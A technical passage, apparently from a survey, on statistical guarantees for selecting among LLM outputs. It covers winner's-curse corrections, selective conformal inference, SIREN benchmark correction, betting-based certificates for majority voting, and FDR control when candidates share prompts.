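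A hybrid method by the economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey limits how far the confidence bound can fall below the winner's observed score. It uses a small part of the error probability for simultaneous bounds on all the candidates, then applies conditional inference to the winner with the extra condition that those bounds hold. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) derives the one-sided version. If the developer uses 0.5 of the 5 percentage points for the simultaneous bounds, the hybrid bound for 100 prompts is never more than about 0.195 below the observed score.

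| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Conditional bound subtracts | Hybrid bound subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.5 | 0.194 |
| 0.05 | 0.159 | 0.161 |
| 0.10 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.082 | 0.085 |

Bonferroni would subtract 0.165 in every row. The hybrid bound is never much worse and is much better when the winner is clear. But as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* notes, the hybrid bound lacks the conditional guarantee and is valid only on average over which candidate wins.

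*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conditional guarantee by changing how the winner is chosen. The method picks the winner at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with the measured value, so a near tie no longer puts the measurement at the edge of a hard cut-off. The user chooses how much selection quality to give up, and a formula converts that into an amount of randomness. In one simulation, the polyhedral intervals were about six times as long as this method's. The developer has to deploy whichever candidate the random draw picks, even if another measured slightly better.

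Whether a developer needs conditional coverage depends on the claim being made. Bakshi and colleagues contrast a claim about drug A, made because drug A won a trial, with a claim about the winning treatment, whichever it is. Only the claim about drug A requires conditional coverage, as would a claim about a named model at the top of a leaderboard. The N answers that a model samples for one prompt are interchangeable before scoring, so a guarantee for "answer 17, given that it won" is no stronger than a guarantee for the winner, averaged over the pools that the model might have drawn.

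### Measuring the winner again

Data splitting avoids the winner's curse without any special theory. The developer chooses the winner on half the questions and measures it on the other half, which gives an unbiased estimate. The standard error on half the questions is 0.071, so the lower bound is 0.116 below that estimate. When one prompt is clearly the best, data splitting does better than Bonferroni, whose bound then averages 0.165 below the truth. When all 100 prompts are equally good, Bonferroni does better, with an average bound of 0.46 compared with 0.384, because the winner's lucky error offsets most of the correction.

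When each candidate has only one measurement, the data can't be split, but data thinning can be used instead if the noise is normal with a known standard error. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) describes a version that adds artificial noise of the same size to each measurement before choosing the winner, then subtracts that noise from the winner's original measurement to estimate its value. The two results are independent, and the interval is √2 times as wide as an ordinary one, as with an even split.

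A developer who can get more labels can do better by testing the winner alone on fresh questions than by using any of these corrections. Testing it on 100 fresh questions adds 1% to the 10,000 used in the original comparison and gives an unbiased measurement with a standard error of 0.05. An ordinary lower confidence bound is then 0.082 below that measurement. The corrections are most useful when fresh labels are unavailable or expensive, as with a fixed public benchmark.

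### The zoom correction

The Bonferroni correction adjusts for all 100 candidates, even if 95 of them had no real chance of winning. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a correction that depends mostly on the candidates that did have a real chance.

The method begins by testing a complete list of possible true values, one for each candidate. The test centers an interval on each value and accepts the list if every candidate's measurement falls inside its interval. These intervals form the acceptance region. Each interval extends above and below its value by either a common radius r or half the gap between that value and the highest value on the list, whichever is larger.

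The procedure starts with a large r and shrinks it until the probability that any measurement falls outside its box reaches α. The boxes of weak candidates stop shrinking when they reach half the gap, while the others continue. Zrnic and Fithian call the final r the active radius.

Suppose the list has a best candidate at 0.80 and a weak one at 0.40, with a standard error of 0.05 and a radius of 0.10. The best candidate's box runs from 0.70 to 0.90. The weak candidate's box extends half the 0.40 gap each way, from 0.20 to 0.60. The boxes don't overlap, so the weak candidate can't win while both measurements stay inside them. The weak candidate's measurement leaves its box only if it is off by more than four standard errors, which has a probability of about 0.00006. The weak candidate therefore uses up almost none of the error probability.

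The true values are unknown, so the method in principle tests every possible list of values and keeps the lists that pass. The true list is among them with probability at least 1 − α. The winner's interval runs from the lowest to the highest value the winner has in the kept lists, which amounts to projecting the kept set onto the winner's coordinate.

Testing every list is impossible in practice, but testing one is enough for each proposed value t of the winner. That list puts every rival as close to t as the measurements allow. Smaller gaps produce a larger radius, so this list gives t the best chance of being kept. A rival with measured value X can be as high as (2X + t)/3, or t itself if X is above t. With X = 0.50 and t = 0.80, this gives 0.60. The gap is then 0.20, so the box extends 0.10 each way and the measured value is exactly on its edge. The method keeps t if it lies within this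 list's radius of the winner's measured value.

The errors can have any dependence, because the test only requires an upper limit on the probability that some measurement leaves its box, and the sum of the candidates' separate probabilities always provides one. When the winner is far ahead, the rivals' boxes are so wide that their measurements have almost no chance of leaving them. Almost all of α is then available for the winner, so its interval approaches the uncorrected one. The hybrid method's interval stays slightly wider than the uncorrected one, because the method sets aside part of the error probability in advance.

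The required lead is large, however. When the separate probabilities are added up in this way, the zoom correction gives the same lower end as Bonferroni unless some candidate trails the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni radius. In the example with a standard error of 0.05, that distance is 0.66, so the zoom correction would rarely help. With 2,500 questions per prompt, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the required distance to 0.13. If four rivals are close to the winner and the other 95 trail it by 0.15, the lower end of a 90% interval, which is comparable to a one-sided 95% bound, is 0.023 below the measured value. It is 0.033 below with Bonferroni and 0.016 below without correction. If all 99 rivals trail by 0.15, the zoom correction also subtracts 0.016, the same as no correction.

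The method can also list the candidates that might truly be the best. Zrnic and Fithian applied it to 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of anonymous model answers. When models were ranked by a standard measure of strength computed from the votes, the method left one model on the list and Bonferroni left two. When they were ranked by average win rate, the method left six and Bonferroni left nine. The guarantee holds on average over possible winners. In the simulation by Bakshi and colleagues, the zoom intervals fell short of their stated coverage when it was calculated given which candidate had won.

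### Prediction sets for selected answers

All these bounds use a measurement of the winner's own quality. A new answer to a user's question usually has a score but no such measurement, so the developer has to predict its quality from calibration examples. When quality is a number, conformal prediction gives a range instead of a set of labels. If 90% of the predictions on the calibration set were within 8 points of the truth, the range for a new answer is roughly the prediction plus or minus 8 points.

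As with the HIV molecules, these ranges can fail for the answers someone chooses to act on, because very high predictions of quality are more likely than most to be too high. In *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024) found that nominal 90% intervals for house prices contained the true price for only 61.5% of the houses their rule selected.

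One repair is to widen the intervals by multiplying the allowed error rate by the fraction of answers selected. If a system picks 50 answers out of 1,000 and the target is 90% coverage among them, each gets a 99.5% interval, since 10% × 50/1,000 is 0.5%. This is valid when the selection doesn't depend on the calibration set, but Bao and colleagues found it too cautious. They instead applied the selection rule to the calibration examples too, and computed the intervals only from those that passed. Coverage for the selected houses rose to 91.4%.

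*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) extended this idea to almost any selection rule. For each selected answer, the method swaps the answer with each calibration example in turn and reruns the selection rule after each swap. If the rule selects the example that has taken the answer's place, that example joins a reference set. The method then computes the selected answer's range from the prediction errors in this set alone.

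If the selected answer were swapped with any example in its reference set, the rule would still select whatever was in the answer's position. Given that the rule selected the item in that position, each of them was therefore equally likely to be there. It follows that the range contains the true quality with probability at least 1 − α, given that the rule selected the answer. If ties have probability zero, the coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most the average of 1/(1 + the size of the reference set), so the ranges are not needlessly wide when that set is large.

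When the rule picks the K highest scorers in a batch, no swapping is necessary. The reference set is the calibration examples that score above the best answer the rule left out. If a system with 2,000 calibration examples picks the top 50 of 1,000 new answers, about 100 of the examples will score above the 51st-ranked answer. The 90% range then uses the 91st smallest error among those 100, instead of the 1,801st smallest among all 2,000.

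A very selective rule can leave few calibration examples or none. At the 90% level, a range based on fewer than nine examples excludes nothing, and experiments have measured the practical effect of this. The developer must also be able to rerun the rule on swapped data, so it can't be an unrecorded judgement. The rule can't depend on the order of the calibration examples. Like conformal selection, the method assumes that each new answer was exchangeable with the calibration examples before selection.

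### Unbiased measurements and reward-model scores

The bounds on winners correct for random noise but assume that the measurements have no systematic error, and a reward model's scores do have it. If the model overrates padded answers by 0.3, a padded winner could have a valid interval of 0.80 to 0.90 for its expected score but a true quality between 0.50 and 0.60. Many reward models return the same score every time for the same answer. The expected score is then known exactly and the interval shrinks to a point, but this provides no more information about quality.

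Splitting the data doesn't remove this kind of error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to improve their chances of employment. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. They then followed the usual practice of predicting each person's chances in each city, choosing the best assignment and using predictions to estimate its benefit. The estimated gain in employment was about 60%, although the true gain was zero. (The researchers behind one published programme have since used a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes to establish its gains.)

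Bastani and colleagues show that such errors can persist even when the model that makes the choice and the model that evaluates it are trained on separate halves of the data. Two models of the same type can share a bias, for instance because both are too simple or pull uncertain predictions towards an average. The choice then favours options that both models overrate. Similarly, two reward models trained on separate halves of the same human comparisons could both overrate long answers.

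The condition does hold when developers compare prompts, programs or model configurations on a random sample of test items with correct labels. Each configuration is tested on every item, and its average result is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on new items of the same kind. Bastani and colleagues make the same exception for trials that give everyone the same treatment and compare a finite number of treatments. The resulting bound applies to the configuration's average accuracy, so a user can't use it to judge whether a particular answer is right.

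### Correcting benchmark scores after a search

Labelled items give biased estimates of accuracy when developers also use them to search for better configurations. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting method called SIREN. It starts once the search has produced a fixed shortlist of prompts or programs, and it needs a separate pool of labelled items. SIREN repeatedly splits this pool in half, uses one half to give each shortlisted configuration a weight, measures the weighted average accuracy on the other half, and averages the results over the splits. To get a confidence interval, it randomly reweights the items many times, accounting for their effect on both the configuration weights and the measured accuracy.

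Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with eleven open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets. The best accuracy on the shortlist exceeded their reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average difference ranged from −0.20 to +0.08 points. Relying on the reported winner led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt in 67 of 176 comparisons, compared with 9 for SIREN.

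Most of that gap comes from the choice of reference value, not from the winner's curse. The reference value is the accuracy of SIREN's own rule, which picks a configuration at random according to the weights. With the settings in these experiments, a configuration that is 10 percentage points more accurate gets only about 10% more weight, so the rule comes close to picking from the shortlist at random. A developer who deploys the top scorer should expect higher accuracy than the reference value.

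Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with how its own rule performed on fresh data. The average absolute error was 0.22 points for the winner's raw score and 0.24 points for SIREN, and both led to the right verdict in 165 of the 176 comparisons. The winner's curse was therefore small in these experiments, perhaps because every configuration answered the same questions and their errors were correlated. In controlled simulations, the raw score overstated performance by more as the number of configurations grew.

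SIREN's theorem covers smooth weighting rules, and a rule that always deploys the top scorer needs the added assumption that the winner isn't nearly tied. In a simulation with near ties, interval coverage fell to 89.8% for such a rule but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% for the smooth version. A developer who wants to deploy the top scorer can use the separate pool of items to apply Bonferroni or the zoom correction to the shortlist, since both allow ties and any dependence among the errors. All three methods require the shortlist to be final before anyone looks at the results on that pool. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search, in which results keep leading to new candidates, to future work.

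## Theorems on sampling until an answer is certified

A system that samples one model repeatedly and returns the most common answer can stop once one answer is clearly ahead, instead of fixing the number of samples in advance. This saves a lot of computation, since an easy question may need only ten samples while a hard one may need more than a thousand. But ordinary tests assume a fixed number of samples, so they don't control the error when sampling stops this way.

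### Why watching the votes breaks an ordinary test

Suppose a model gives answer A exactly half the time, and a developer wants to know whether A has a majority. If the developer fixes the number of samples at 20 in advance, a binomial test at the 5% level requires at least 15 votes for A, which happens 2% of the time. If the developer instead runs the 5% test after every sample and stops as soon as it passes, the chance of wrongly concluding that A has a majority within 20 samples is about 10%. If the model's only other answer is B and the developer tests whichever answer is ahead, the chance of a false majority is about 20%. With unlimited samples, the developer is certain to find a false majority eventually, because a random lead eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard errors.

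Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (1945) allows a check after every sample but needs two hypotheses fixed in advance. In *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, Singh and Chowdhury (2026) tried a version that takes its hypotheses from the first few samples and restarts whenever a new answer takes the lead. This version works well as a rule of thumb, but each restart adds another chance of stopping by luck, and Wald's theorem doesn't cover it.

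### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

The repair measures evidence by the wealth of a bettor who starts with 1 and, before each new sample, stakes part of it at even odds that the model will answer A. If A's true probability is one half or less, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so no betting strategy can raise the bettor's expected wealth above 1. If A has a majority, a sensible bettor's wealth grows over time. The running wealth is an e-process, and its value whenever the developer stops is an e-value, the same measure of evidence that can replace p-values in a batch.

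If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality, 1939). Suppose α is 0.05 and the bettor quits on reaching 20. The expected wealth is still at most 1 and the wealth is never negative, so the chance of holding 20 is at most 1/20. The bound covers every moment at once, so the developer can check the wealth after each sample and stop for any reason.

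The stakes can depend on everything seen so far, but the bettor has to place each one before seeing the next sample.

### One betting account per answer

The developer usually doesn't know in advance which answer to bet on. Singh and Chowdhury's method, e-RWSC, opens a separate account for every distinct answer that the model produces:

1. When an answer first appears, open its account with a wealth of 1. This first appearance doesn't count as a win.
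2. Before each later sample, estimate every answer's probability and choose its stake. If the estimate is one half or less, stake nothing.
3. After the sample, update all the accounts.
4. Certify the j-th distinct answer if its wealth reaches j(j+1)/α, and stop.
5. If the budget runs out first, return the answer with the largest reward-weighted share of the samples, without a certificate.

The thresholds split the error budget α among the answers as in the earlier example of an open-ended search over prompts. The j-th answer's share is 1/(j(j+1)), and the shares never add up to more than 1. At α = 0.05, the wealth threshold is 40 for the first answer, 120 for the second and 240 for the third. By Ville's inequality, an answer without a majority reaches its threshold with probability at most its share of α, so the chance of ever certifying any such answer is at most α. This bound holds even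 if the leading answer changes during sampling, because each answer's wealth is tracked separately.

A reward model influences the stakes. The method estimates an answer's probability from how often later samples agree with it and from its reward-weighted share, which counts as four extra observations. A poor reward model leads to poor bets and slower certification, but the error bound still holds because the model can't turn an unfavourable bet into a favourable one.

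If an answer's true probability is θ, wealth grows fastest when the bettor stakes a fraction 2θ − 1 of it each time, a rule known as the Kelly bet. For θ = 0.8 that is 60%, so an agreeing sample multiplies the wealth by 1.6 and any other sample multiplies it by 0.4. The average growth in log wealth per sample is then

θ ln(2θ) + (1 − θ) ln(2(1 − θ)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between θ and one half, a measure of how easily data can tell the two apart. Dividing ln 40 by this rate gives the approximate cost of certifying the first answer seen at α = 0.05.

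| How often the model gives the answer | Fraction of wealth staked | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 80% | 60% | 19 |
| 70% | 40% | 45 |
| 60% | 20% | 180 |
| 55% | 10% | 740 |

These figures assume the best stake from the start, so real runs tend to take somewhat longer. The number of samples needed rises steeply near one half. A stricter error level adds relatively few samples, and cutting α tenfold, to 0.005, raises the number needed at 80% only from 19 to 31.

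### Certifying the most common answer without a majority

On hard questions, a model may not give any answer more than half the time. It might give one answer 30% of the time and hundreds of others at most 10% of the time each. In this case e-RWSC should certify nothing, but CITE, the method of Ota and colleagues, can certify the 30% answer as the most common one.

CITE requires the developer to name the target answer before the test begins, for instance from a separate pilot batch whose votes don't count. The bettor then bets on the target against each rival, and samples that match neither leave that wealth unchanged. CITE stops when two conditions hold at once:

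- The target's wealth against the current runner-up is at least 3/α. Its wealth against every other observed rival is then at least as high, because those rivals have no more votes.
- A lower confidence bound on the target's probability is above an upper bound on the probability of any answer that hasn't appeared yet. At α = 0.05, the upper bound is about 6.6% after 100 samples.

If the target isn't the unique most common answer, some rival is at least as probable. If that rival has appeared, CITE can stop only if the wealth against it has reached 3/α, which happens with probability at most α/3. If it hasn't appeared, CITE can stop only if one of the two confidence bounds has failed, and each fails with probability at most α/3. The probability of certifying a wrong target is therefore at most α, however many possible answers there are. In the 30% example, ruling out a 10% runner-up takes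 about 80 samples at α = 0.05 with the best stakes. Ota and colleagues also prove that no valid method can improve much on CITE's sample count in general, unless the target is very rare.

*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) presents the earlier Martingale Majority Certificate (MMC), which certifies whichever answer is currently ahead. MMC tracks one wealth for the leader against the runner-up and another for the leader against all remaining answers combined, and stops when both reach 1/α. In the 30% example, the leader is not more likely than the remaining answers combined, so MMC would almost never certify.

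MMC's guarantee also has a gap. Its theorem covers only cases where the current leader is no better than its rivals at every round. Ota and colleagues point out that the right answer can lead while the wealth grows, and a wrong answer can then be in the lead at the moment of stopping. They fix this by keeping a separate wealth for each combination of leader and rivals, which divides the allowed error rate among them and requires more samples. In their simulations, the original MMC certified a wrong answer at most 1.4% of the time at a nominal 5%, so the gap may matter more for the proof than in practice.

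Ota and colleagues tested CITE with two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b, on competition mathematics, olympiad science and emergency-room decisions. With Qwen3-30B on the emergency-room cases, CITE certified at least 98% of targets after about 12 samples on average. On the science problems, where gpt-oss-20b gave around 250 distinct answers per problem, CITE certified about twice as often as MMC at the largest budget. When they named the runner-up as the target, the highest false-certification rate for any method was 5.2%, against a nominal 5%.

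### Accuracy on certified answers

Singh and Chowdhury tested e-RWSC with five language models, four reward models and four benchmarks, mostly at α = 0.1. Their largest budget was 512 samples per problem, for Qwen2.5-3B on the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500.

| Method | Problems certified | Accuracy on certified answers | Accuracy on all problems | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-RWSC | 65.2% | 94.5% | 78.0% | 196 |
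| CITE | 85.8% | 83.7% | 77.4% | 125 |
| MMC | not given | 88.9% | 77.4% | 218 |
| Majority vote | none | – | 77.4% | 512 |
| Best-of-N | none | – | 69.8% | 512 |

e-RWSC and CITE certified answers to different sets of problems, so their accuracies on certified answers don't show that e-RWSC picks better answers. The percentages imply that e-RWSC certified 326 answers, of which 18 were wrong, and that CITE certified 429, of which 70 were wrong. CITE therefore certified 52 more wrong answers and 51 more right ones, as one would expect if the additional problems were mostly ones where the model had no majority answer. Over all 500 problems, the two methods' accuracies differ by less than a percentage point.

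Sampling stopped after fewer than eight samples on about 225 problems. With these settings e-RWSC needs at least seven samples, so on almost half the problems the model gave the same answer seven times in a row. With a limit of 24 samples, accuracy on certified answers was 99.2%, and the average sample counts imply about 264 certificates. Raising the limit to 512 therefore added roughly 62 certificates, of which about 16 were wrong. The theorem gives the late certificates the same protection as the early ones, but the late ones were much less likely to be correct.

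At a budget of 24, swapping reward models barely changed the average number of samples, which was 15.7 with the weakest model and 15.5 with the strongest. But overall accuracy rose from 72.6% to 78.6%, probably because the reward model helps choose the answer when e-RWSC issues no certificate.

### A confidently mistaken model

A certificate can be valid even when the answer is wrong, as in the earlier example of a model that gives a wrong answer 60% of the time. A wrong answer can even be certified sooner than a correct one. e-RWSC needs about 19 samples to certify a wrong answer that the model gives 80% of the time, and about 740 to certify a correct answer that it gives 55% of the time.

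Singh and Chowdhury checked for false certificates by comparing each certified answer with its frequency over all 512 samples, and found none at α = 0.1. So apparently the model does give the 18 wrong answers above more than half the time, and certifying them was not a statistical error.

The missing premise is that the model's majority answer is correct. Without it, the theorem gives only this:

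share of prompts with a wrong certified answer ≤ α + share of prompts whose majority answer is wrong

More samples or a smaller α can shrink the first term but not the second, which varies widely between models and tasks. The second term can't be estimated from the votes, because a wrong majority looks the same as a right one. For CITE, the same inequality holds with "most common" in place of "majority".

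Estimating the second term requires labelled examples. If the developers had fixed e-RWSC's settings before looking at the MATH500 results, they could treat "e-RWSC issued a certificate" as an acceptance rule and apply the exact binomial bound to its 18 errors in 326. The selective error on new problems of the same kind would then be at most about 8%, with 95% confidence. Because this bound comes entirely from the labels, it would be just as valid for a stopping rule with no supporting theorem, such as the restarted Wald test, though the error rate might be higher.

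The same is true of rules that use confidence scores. *CGES* (2025) uses the model's token probabilities or a reward model to compute a probability for each candidate answer, and stops when one answer's probability is high enough. If the scores are well calibrated, this probability directly measures how likely the answer is to be correct, but checking the calibration also requires labels.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan analyse a training method that uses no labels and rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote. They show that it shifts probability towards the majority answer, which makes certification faster whether or not that answer is right. On any prompt where the majority is wrong, training would therefore strengthen the wrong answer. In their tests of related rewards on MATH-500, voting accuracy for one 7-billion-parameter model rose from 62.2% to 85.6%, so the majority was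 right often enough for training to help.

An independent correctness check can help without weakening the certificate if it can only delay or block stopping. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, use this design to decide when a model has written enough of a single answer. Their e-process measures how much more confident the full model is than a deliberately weakened copy, which does not directly measure correctness. In one comparison, 18.5% of stopped outputs were wrong without the check, and 10.9% were wrong when stopping also required reaching the end of a sentence and passing a simple verifier.

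### Samples that share a starting point

All three voting theorems assume that the samples for a prompt are independent. Some systems save computation by writing the opening of an argument once and sampling many continuations from it. Suppose half of all openings lead to answer A 90% of the time and the other half lead to it 5% of the time. Overall, the model gives A 47.5% of the time, which is not a majority. But a developer who samples from a single opening has about an even chance of soon certifying A.

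Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, prove that such a certificate is valid for the opening that was drawn, but not for the model's answers to the prompt in general. The developer needs new openings to certify those answers, because more continuations of the same opening only make the estimate for that opening more precise.

Certificates for single prompts can also mislead about a whole task. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe sampled Claude Haiku 4.5 30 times on each of 150 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They used ten samples to name an answer and the other twenty to test whether it had a majority. At α = 0.05, they certified a majority on 24% of the problems. But averaged over all the problems, the named answer matched only about 42% of the test samples, and the most common answer was correct on just 38% of the problems. A single e-process that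 treated each problem as one observation never reached its threshold when they resampled the problems. For a claim about the whole task, sampling a new problem is more useful than sampling an old one again, unless starting a new problem requires extra resources.

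## What the theorems require when many candidates share one prompt

If a system draws 32 candidates for each of 100 prompts, a developer might want to run the Benjamini–Hochberg rule on all 3,200 answers at once. Candidates for the same prompt share its difficulty and its pitfalls, so their scores are not independent. The rule's guarantee on the false discovery rate (FDR) holds under only some kinds of dependence.

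### Dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg rule allows

With independent p-values, the rule keeps the FDR at or below α times the share of bad answers in the batch. The same bound holds under a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a higher p-value for one bad answer never makes high p-values for the others less likely. Formally, a set of p-value lists is increasing if raising any of the values in one of its lists always gives another list in the set. The condition is that the probability of every increasing set, given the p-value of any one bad answer, never falls as that p-value rises.

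Some scoring methods violate this condition. If a judge model's scores for a prompt's candidates must add up to 100%, raising one score means lowering at least one other. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes that any negative correlation between one-sided tests breaks the condition.

Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the usual rule controls the FDR under every kind of dependence if α is first divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. The divisor is about 5.2 for 100 tests and 7.5 for 1,000. In the earlier worked example with ten answers and α = 0.2, the divisor is 2.9, and the rule accepts three answers instead of six. Wang and Ramdas explain in *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) that no smaller divisor works in general, because some forms of dependence raise the FDR by that full factor.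 *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) gives a bound without the logarithmic factor for certain kinds of negative dependence.

### Why a shared calibration set is harmless

Conformal p-values in a batch are never fully independent, because they all use the same calibration answers. If the bad calibration answers happen to score unusually low, all the p-values come out too small.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied the case where every calibration example satisfies the null hypothesis. With n calibration examples, the correlation between two null p-values is then 1/(n + 2), or about 0.005 when n = 199. They proved that this dependence is of the positive kind that the Benjamini–Hochberg rule allows, so the rule keeps its FDR bound on average over calibration sets.

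Even a correlation this small can invalidate other methods. Fisher's combination test pools all the p-values to test whether every null hypothesis is true. With three times as many new examples as calibration examples, its error rate approaches 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%, because thousands of tiny correlations add up.

The proof by Bates and colleagues assumes that the new null examples are independent of one another. Candidates that share a prompt generally violate both this assumption and the exchangeability condition of Jin and Candès.

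### Independent draws that become dependent

Suppose a model answers half of all prompts correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. For any given prompt the draws are independent, and over all prompts each draw is wrong half the time. But if the first draw is wrong, the prompt is probably a hard one, and the second draw is then wrong 82% of the time. The correlation between the two draws is 0.64, more than a hundred times the correlation that comes from sharing 199 calibration examples. (Real systems vary widely in how alike their repeated samples are.)

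When candidates share prompts, the natural assumption is hierarchical exchangeability. This means that the joint distribution stays the same if we reorder the prompts, keeping each prompt's candidates with it, or reorder the candidates within a prompt. The assumption holds if the prompts are random draws from one source and the model samples a fixed number of independent answers to each.

Under this assumption, a developer can still compute a valid p-value for any single candidate by picking one candidate at random from each calibration prompt and ranking the new candidate among them. The new candidate and the picked ones are exchangeable because each comes from a different prompt. A problem arises when the Benjamini–Hochberg rule combines the p-values of several candidates from the same prompt.

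### A counterexample with two candidates per prompt

Lee and Ren (2026), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, constructed a case where the rule exceeds its target. The case is easiest to follow when every answer is bad, so accepting any of them is an error. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and with a large calibration set the p-value is one minus the score. For a batch of two candidates and α = 0.2, the rule accepts a candidate that scores at least 0.9, and it accepts both if both score at least 0.8.

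If the two scores were independent, the rule would accept something exactly 20% of the time. Lee and Ren instead make the second score a copy of the first when the first lies between 0.8 and 0.9 or between 0.1 and 0.2. Otherwise the second score is the mirror image of the first, so 0.95 pairs with 0.05. Two things can now go wrong:

- In 10% of pairs, both scores lie between 0.8 and 0.9, and the rule accepts both.
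- In 20% of pairs, one score is above 0.9 and the other below 0.1, and the rule accepts the higher one.

The FDR is therefore 30%, or 1.5 times the target. The Benjamini–Yekutieli divisor for two tests is also 1.5, so no other dependence between two valid p-values could produce a higher FDR.

Lee and Ren simulated the design 10,000 times with 100 calibration pairs and one new pair. The FDR was 12.1%, 26.0% and 40.1% at targets of 10%, 20% and 30%. These rates are below 1.5 times their targets because the calibration set is small. Lee and Ren describe a pass mark of 0.9 for quality, but their figures match the version above, in which every answer is bad. With a pass mark of 0.9, the same arithmetic gives rates at or below all three targets.

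Draws that are independent given the prompt can raise the FDR nearly as much as copies and mirror images, which language models don't produce. Suppose that on one prompt in ten, every bad answer scores between 0.8 and 0.9, perhaps because the prompt tends to produce a mistake that the scorer rates highly. On the other prompts, each draw has an 11% chance of scoring above 0.9 and never lands between 0.8 and 0.9. Each p-value is still valid by itself. But the rule accepts both candidates on every prompt of the first kind and at least one candidate on 21% of the others, so the FDR is 29% at a target of 20%.

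In both examples the batch has a single prompt, so that prompt's candidates alone determine how many answers the rule accepts. In a batch with many prompts, one prompt has little influence on that number. This probably explains why the ordinary rule did well in Lee and Ren's less contrived simulations, which had 20 to 200 new groups. The rule is riskiest when a batch has only a few prompts and many candidates for each.

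### The repair with conformal e-values

Wang and Ramdas proved that the e-value form of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, known as e-BH, controls the FDR however the e-values depend on one another. With m candidates, every accepted one has an e-value e of at least m/(αR), where R is the number accepted. Each accepted bad candidate adds 1/R to the bad share, and 1/R is at most αe/m. The FDR, which is the expected bad share, is therefore at most α/m times the sum of the expected e-values of the bad candidates. Each of those expectations is at most one and there are at most m of them, so the FDR is at most α. The proof needs no assumption about dependence because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations.

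Lee and Ren supply e-values for grouped data. For each new prompt, their method finds the most lenient cutoff at which the estimated share of bad answers is acceptable, and it counts only candidates from the *other* new prompts as accepted. With K calibration prompts and one randomly picked candidate from each, a new candidate above its cutoff gets the e-value

e = (K + 1) / (1 + number of picked calibration answers that are bad and above the cutoff).

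A candidate below the cutoff gets zero.

Suppose there are 199 calibration prompts, and three of the answers picked for them are bad and score above the cutoff. A new candidate that also scores above the cutoff gets an e-value of 200/4 = 50. If the new candidate is bad, the pool of 200 contains four bad answers above the cutoff. Any member of the pool was equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new one would be among those four was 4/200. Multiplying 50 by 4/200 gives an expected value of one, which satisfies the definition of an e-value. The argument works because the cutoff doesn't depend on the other candidates for the new prompt, which carry information about the new candidate that they don't carry about the calibration answers.

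With 40 new candidates and α = 0.2, e-BH accepts k of them if each has an e-value of at least 200/k. It therefore accepts candidates with an e-value of 50 if there are at least four, but accepts nothing if there are only three. To make such near misses rarer, Lee and Ren recommend computing the cutoffs at a level slightly below α, such as 0.9α.

Picking one calibration candidate per prompt at random can lead two analysts with the same data to accept different answers. Lee and Ren's alternative uses every calibration candidate, weighting each by one over the number of candidates that share its prompt. It always gives the same result for the same data, but it accepted fewer of the good candidates in their simulations. It also needs a label for every calibration candidate, so 200 prompts with 32 candidates each require 6,400 labels instead of 200.

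Both versions kept the FDR below its target in the simulations. The random version found almost as many good candidates as the ordinary rule did, so the guarantee reduced power only slightly in those tests. The random version's power depends mostly on the number of calibration prompts, and drawing more candidates for each prompt does not replace labelling new prompts.

### When the number of candidates depends on the prompt

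Lee and Ren also assume that the size of a group is unrelated to its contents. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption, that the number of observations in a group carries no information about the group's distribution. A system satisfies this assumption if it always draws 32 candidates, or if it picks the number at random before it sees the prompt.

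When a system samples until a candidate passes, the number of candidates depends on how hard the prompt is. Suppose candidates pass 90% of the time on easy prompts and 10% of the time on hard ones, and the two types are equally common. The system draws an average of 1.1 candidates for an easy prompt and 10 for a hard one, so 90% of all its candidates come from hard prompts. Picking one candidate from each calibration prompt gives a comparison group in which only half come from hard prompts. The order within a prompt also matters, because the last candidate is always the one that passed. Sampling until a vote is decisive, as e-RWSC and CITE do, creates the same problem for anyone who later pools the individual samples.

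Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) relaxed part of this assumption in *Conformal Selection for Hierarchical Streaming Data*, for candidates that arrive one at a time from several groups. Their method gives each new candidate two e-values, one from comparing it with bad calibration answers in its own group and one from comparing it with a random bad answer from each other group. It averages the two and applies an online version of e-BH, which can accept a candidate late but never withdraws an acceptance. The FDR bound holds at every time step.

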